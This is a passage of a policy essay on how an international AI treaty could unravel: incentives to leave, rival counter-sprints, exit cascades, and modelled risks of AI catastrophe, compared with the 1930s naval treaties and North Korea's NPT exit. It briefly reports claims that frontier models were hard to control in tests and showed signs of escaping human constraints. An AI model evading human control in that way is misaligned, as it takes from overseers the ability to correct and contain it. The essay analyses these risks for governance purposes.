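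Most people would probably say that extinction is more than twice as bad as winning a race is good. But leaders may weigh these outcomes differently from their citizens. One commenter on the essay points out that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would extend their own life. Such a leader might accept a risk that most citizens would reject.

### How governments and developers see the risk

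Many of the best-known estimates of the risk are below 34%. Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put it at 20% in 2023. In a survey that year, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People with these views would probably think a hurried national sprint riskier than AI development in general. But a 20% risk would not deter a government with the values in Gan's game, though it would deter one that considered catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good.

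*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that by late 2026 many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

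These reports come from unnamed sources, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

Neither company had stopped developing AI, so serious concern does not necessarily lead to restraint. But each company knows that its competitors will continue if it stops. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race because it would happen even without him. A state in a working treaty would have less reason to think that a race would happen anyway.

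Evidence about governments is thinner. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay suggests that senior Chinese officials consider the danger a legitimate subject, but it does not show how much risk they would accept in a crisis. Public warnings can also serve diplomatic purposes, such as encouraging a rival to slow down.

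Governments that signed a treaty would probably be more worried about losing control of AI than governments were in 2025. But the government that decides whether to leave may not be the one that signed. The American administration that left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 had not negotiated it.

### When fear helps the state that leaves

If one state leaves the treaty, the others must decide whether to sprint too, despite the danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of losing control of AI won't deter them. Suppose that any superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a rival will certainly build one. A state then faces the same 30% risk whether it races or waits, but it can win only if it races. The danger therefore doesn't affect its decision, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan expects the race to continue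 even after a serious accident, because the prize for winning would remain.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, is more optimistic. In Tan's summary, it finds that restraint can be stable if the harm from uncontrolled AI is greater than the advantage of building it first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins. A state considering exit from a working treaty faces that choice, because leaving would create a danger it could otherwise avoid. Once it had left, its rivals would be in the situation Tan describes.

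Tan's argument depends on two strong assumptions, that the state finishing second loses almost everything and that its own sprint adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe. But nuclear weapons might still protect a state that finishes second. Gan instead assumes that a second sprint raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, in which case a frightened rival might prefer to wait.

The next table applies Gan's payoffs to different levels of risk. It assumes that a second sprint always doubles the risk and that the rival could respond in time.

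| Chance of catastrophe with one sprint | Value to the rival of responding | Value to the rival of waiting | Value of leaving the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Staying in the treaty is worth 2.5, so leaving is attractive only in the 30% row. At a 10% or 20% risk, the rival would respond and undo the gain from leaving. At 40%, the rival would not respond, but the sprint would be too dangerous to start. Leaving is attractive between about 28% and 34%, where the risk would deter the rival from responding but would not deter the first state from leaving.

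This range is narrow, and it disappears if a second sprint adds a fixed 20 percentage points instead of doubling the risk. Disagreement about the danger could cause the same problem over a much wider range. If one government put the risk of a single sprint at 10% and knew that its rival put it at 30%, the first government could leave the treaty and expect no counter-sprint. It would have more reason to leave than its more cautious rival, whose threat to sprint in response would be weaker.

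A rival that fears losing control of AI could still use sabotage, which would not require it to build dangerous AI. Greater fear could therefore make its threat to restart AI development less believable and its threat to attack data centres more believable.

The balance would also change during a treaty as safety research reduced the risk. In Gan's high-risk case, the leader would not respond to a breakout in the first six months, so no amount of inspection could deter one during that time. In that case, with Gan's usual inspection costs, the agreement could hold only until month 10.4.

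Gan also considers a milder case, in which the chance of catastrophe is 25% for a full-speed sprint and 28% for a race between two states. The threat to restart is then believable from the first day, but restraint prevents less harm, so the two states will pay less for inspections. The agreement can hold for only 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if inspections cost half as much. Safety research could therefore both make a counter-sprint more believable and weaken a treaty, because a government that trusted its ability to control AI would have less reason to stay in the treaty.

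## What happens if other states leave too?

If one state left, its main rival might restart AI development, and every other member would have to decide whether the treaty was still worth keeping. In an exit cascade, each departure gives the remaining members another reason to leave. Scher and colleagues warn that if one state left to race for advanced AI, others might follow, and conclude that their agreement needs barriers to withdrawal.

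### How a cascade could unfold

If the United States left, China would face the most urgent decision, because it is the only other country with a large frontier AI industry. MIRI expects the remaining members to try sabotage if they discover a sprint to develop advanced AI. But members that have their own chips and doubt that sabotage will work may abandon the treaty's limits and race too.

Other countries would have less compute to race with, because their small share of the world's AI compute is divided among dozens of governments. A few might try to race alone, but most would choose between joining a larger project, hosting its data centres, and staying in the treaty. Hosting would bring investment and perhaps early access to better AI, but it would also make the host a target, since the draft treaty allows attacks on superintelligence projects anywhere.

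After an American exit, the coalition would have less to offer its members. MIRI wants to attract members with shared computing clusters and useful AI applications, and to ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. But the best models would then probably be outside the agreement. Companies in member countries would have customers asking for those models and would press their governments to lift the limits. Some of their best researchers might move to the United States, and MIRI thinks even a few departures could matter a great deal.

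Each departure would also add a country to monitor and leave fewer governments to share the cost. MIRI expects small countries to be the most reluctant to pay, because the cost is large relative to their economies and they have little intelligence infrastructure of their own.

Later departures would probably matter much less than the first two. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up. A country that far behind could hardly affect a race lasting 18 months, unless it contributed chips or researchers to one of the leaders.

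### What a counter-sprint does to the lead

Suppose two states have equal chips and equally good AI when one of them leaves, and the other restarts *h* months later. In Gan's model, capability rises from 0 to 1 during an 18-month sprint. If both states' stocks of chips keep growing throughout, then *t* months after the exit their capabilities are

leaver: −log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1))

follower: −log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 2^(h/12)))

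With a three-month delay, the gap in capability grows from 0.04 when the follower restarts to 0.29 when the leaver finishes. Over the same period, the lead in time shrinks from three months to just over one, because the follower restarts with more chips than the leaver started with.

The lead would stay at exactly three months if the treaty had also frozen the supply of chips and each state's stock started growing again only when that state restarted. The follower would then repeat the leaver's path three months later, and the final gap would be 0.51.

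The table shows the follower's capability at the moment the leaver reaches 1, calculated from Gan's equations. The third and fourth columns assume that both stocks of chips grow throughout, and the fourth adds copying at Gan's usual rate. The last column assumes the follower has a third of the leaver's compute and no copying.

| Delay in months | Chips grow only after restart | Chips grow throughout | With copying | A third of the compute |
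|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

A second state that has the same compute and restarts AI development three months after the first finishes three months behind if chip stocks grow only after restart, about five weeks behind if they grow throughout, and a week behind if it copies the first state's work. A second state with a third of the first state's compute finishes seven and a half months behind.

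Theft late in the sprint could shrink the leaver's lead. If the weaker follower stole the leaver's model in month 15, its capability would jump from 0.18 to 0.49. It would reach 0.71 by the time the leaver finished, and would finish about two months later. If it stole the model in month 6 instead, it would be at only 0.40 when the leaver finished, because it would have to do most of the later research with fewer chips.

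If an equal rival responded with its own sprint, the first state to leave would therefore be the only one with the finished system for days to months. That might be long enough for a cyberattack on the rival's data centres, but not for building new weapons. The first state would also have little to exploit before the system was finished. A year after its exit, with a three-month delay and the number of chips growing throughout, it would be at 0.29 and the rival at 0.22.

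### Does a second sprint make catastrophe more likely?

Gan simulates AI development by a leader and a follower six months behind. The simulated chance of an AI catastrophe is 80% if both race at full speed. It falls to 29% if the leader first pauses for 12 months to do safety research while the follower races, and to 27% if both pause for 12 months.

Most of the benefit comes from using the pause for safety research. If the leader stopped for a year but used all its chips to serve customers, the risk would be 71%. All these numbers are illustrative and rest on Gan's high-end assumption that the risk is 75% if the leader alone sprints at full speed.

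The figures for the two pauses are close because Gan assumes all danger ends when the first state finishes. The leader still wins after its pause, with safer methods, and the follower never reaches the most dangerous stage. Gan suggests the winner might end the danger through "a defensive intervention". But a state that could shut down a rival's AI programme would already have much of what makes a lead decisive, so anyone who relies on the low figures here is assuming part of what they need to prove.

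If the winner cannot stop its rival, both programmes continue until they finish. The chance of catastrophe is then 99% if both states race and 94% if only the leader pauses. Even if both states pause for 24 months, it is still 79%, compared with 7% if the first state to finish ends the danger.

Sharing safety research would help in that case. If the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the 94% would fall to 47%. A state that had joined a race could still benefit from telling its rival how to control AI, although some of that knowledge might also make the rival's AI more useful.

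Slowing down during a race can increase the total risk. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high. The rule reduces the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the total from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader mainly near the end of the race, which gives the follower time to build highly capable AI with weaker safety methods.

### The naval treaties, 1934–1941

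Japan asked the other powers to leave the Washington Naval Treaty with it, but none agreed, and it gave notice alone on 29 December 1934. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* denied that Japan intended any "naval aggrandisement". In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), replied that the limits would remain in force until the end of 1936, which left two years to negotiate.

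Japan walked out of a naval conference in London in January 1936, but Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in March that capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. An "escalator clause" let them move to 16-inch guns if Japan or Italy still refused to sign by April 1937, and they could exceed the other limits if a country outside the treaty did.

Britain planned to ask Japan not to do anything that would trigger the clause and "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a telegram published by the U.S. Department of State. Japan rejected the gun limit on 27 March 1937, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard, 1937). That November, Japan secretly began building the first of two battleships of about 64,000 tons.

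Time reported that the three treaty powers, Britain, the United States and France, heard rumours of 46,000-ton Japanese ships and asked Japan whether they were true. In February 1938 Japan refused to disclose its plans. Britain and the United States then announced that they would exceed the 35,000-ton limit because Japan had not promised to respect it, according to The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938). France kept to the limit as long as other European powers did, and the three later agreed on a new ceiling of 45,000 tons.

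More than three years had passed between Japan's notice and that announcement. The remaining members could wait that long because a battleship took over three years to build. But waiting left Britain at a disadvantage. It kept 14-inch guns on its new battleships because changing the design would have delayed them by 18 months, while Japan's largest battleships carried 18-inch guns.

The largest American response came in July 1940, when Congress authorised another 1.325 million tons of warships. The US Navy's wartime account, reproduced in GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*, puts the expansion at about 70%. It also records the navy's fear that Germany would capture Britain, so Japan's exit was only one cause of the American build-up.

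Leaving the treaty did not give Japan a decisive lead, but the response helped give it a reason to attack early. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War* records that on 1 November 1941 Japan's navy minister told a government conference that the navy had a very good chance of winning the opening operations "with the present power ratio". Japan attacked Pearl Harbor five weeks later. A rival's rush to catch up in AI could similarly tempt the state that left first to act while it was still ahead, but the whole sequence might take months instead of seven years.

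### The nuclear cascade that did not happen

When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, many officials expected others to follow. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the US Senate a month later that the domino theory of the 21st century might be nuclear. In December 2004 a United Nations panel warned of a possible "cascade of proliferation". Japan and South Korea had the industry and expertise to build bombs, and both were within range of North Korean missiles.

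But Finke notes that no state other than North Korea has used the treaty's withdrawal clause, and no other country has tested its first nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2006. Some governments did try to acquire the means to make nuclear weapons. In 2007, Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that North Korea had helped to build.

American protection probably did the most to keep Japan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons. After North Korea's first test, the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, travelled to the region and promised to defend Japan with the full range of American forces. In 2023, South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb, and the United States gave it a greater say in planning for nuclear war. Both countries also depended on trade and imported nuclear fuel, which they could have lost by leaving the treaty.

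When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other states could wait before deciding whether to leave too. North Korea needed years to build a useful arsenal, and Japan could still have started its own programme later. Nobody thought that a few bombs would let North Korea disarm everyone else.

Some of these restraints would apply to smaller countries if a state left an AI treaty. Most of them lack the chips to develop advanced AI quickly, and allies of a major power could rely on its protection or hope to share its AI, unless that power had itself left the treaty. But advanced AI, unlike a bomb, could earn money, so companies would have a stronger reason to seek an end to the limits.

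China and the United States have no stronger ally to protect them from each other. If AI progress accelerated, each would also lose much more by waiting than Japan did in 2003. The main rival would therefore probably behave more like the naval powers of the 1930s, and smaller states more like North Korea's neighbours.

### Could the remaining members stay together?

MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Its draft would also forbid members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. These measures could contain a small country that left, but containing the United States or China would be much harder.

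If China left, the others might not have to race immediately. Suppose China and the United States start with equally good AI and their present shares of compute, and neither copies the other. Under Gan's equations, China would need about 31 months to reach 1 and would be at only 0.09 after a year. The United States could restart two years after China and still finish at about the same time. That would leave time for sanctions and negotiation, although China might use its temporary lead.

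If the United States left, the other countries would have little chance of winning a race, but pooling their compute would help. With the present shares of compute, they could together do research about 1.7 times as fast as China alone. Even if they spent nine months negotiating first, they would be slightly further along when the American sprint finished in month 18 than China would be if it had started alone on the first day. In both cases, they would be less than a fifth of the way to the finish.

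States could lay some of the groundwork for a joint AI project before anyone left the treaty. Scher and colleagues' staged plan includes pooled resources that let countries benefit from AI without building fully independent programmes. A coalition that already shared data centres could use them to start a joint project much faster than governments that had to negotiate ownership and security during a crisis.

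Finke sees a joint project as a possible way to relax an AI treaty safely, because the project's members could decide together how much to spend on safety. But after an exit, they would be under pressure to spend less. Finke also warns that such a project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become more powerful than any single member. Chinese leaders might find it hard to accept that other governments could stop them from using most of China's AI.

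The remaining members could instead copy the escalator clause, agreeing in advance to raise their limits by a fixed amount if an outsider exceeded them, and continuing to inspect one another. This would give each government an alternative to leaving when it felt threatened. But the naval powers could see a battleship under construction, or at least hear rumours of one, years before it entered service. An AI coalition might have to raise its limits without knowing how far the departing state had progressed.

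A coalition that could not catch up might gain more by keeping its training limits and using its chips to defend itself. It could use its existing models to search military and civilian networks for flaws, and help vulnerable members fix them. This would avoid adding a second dangerous programme and could make a short American lead harder to exploit, though it would not stop the United States from building superintelligence.
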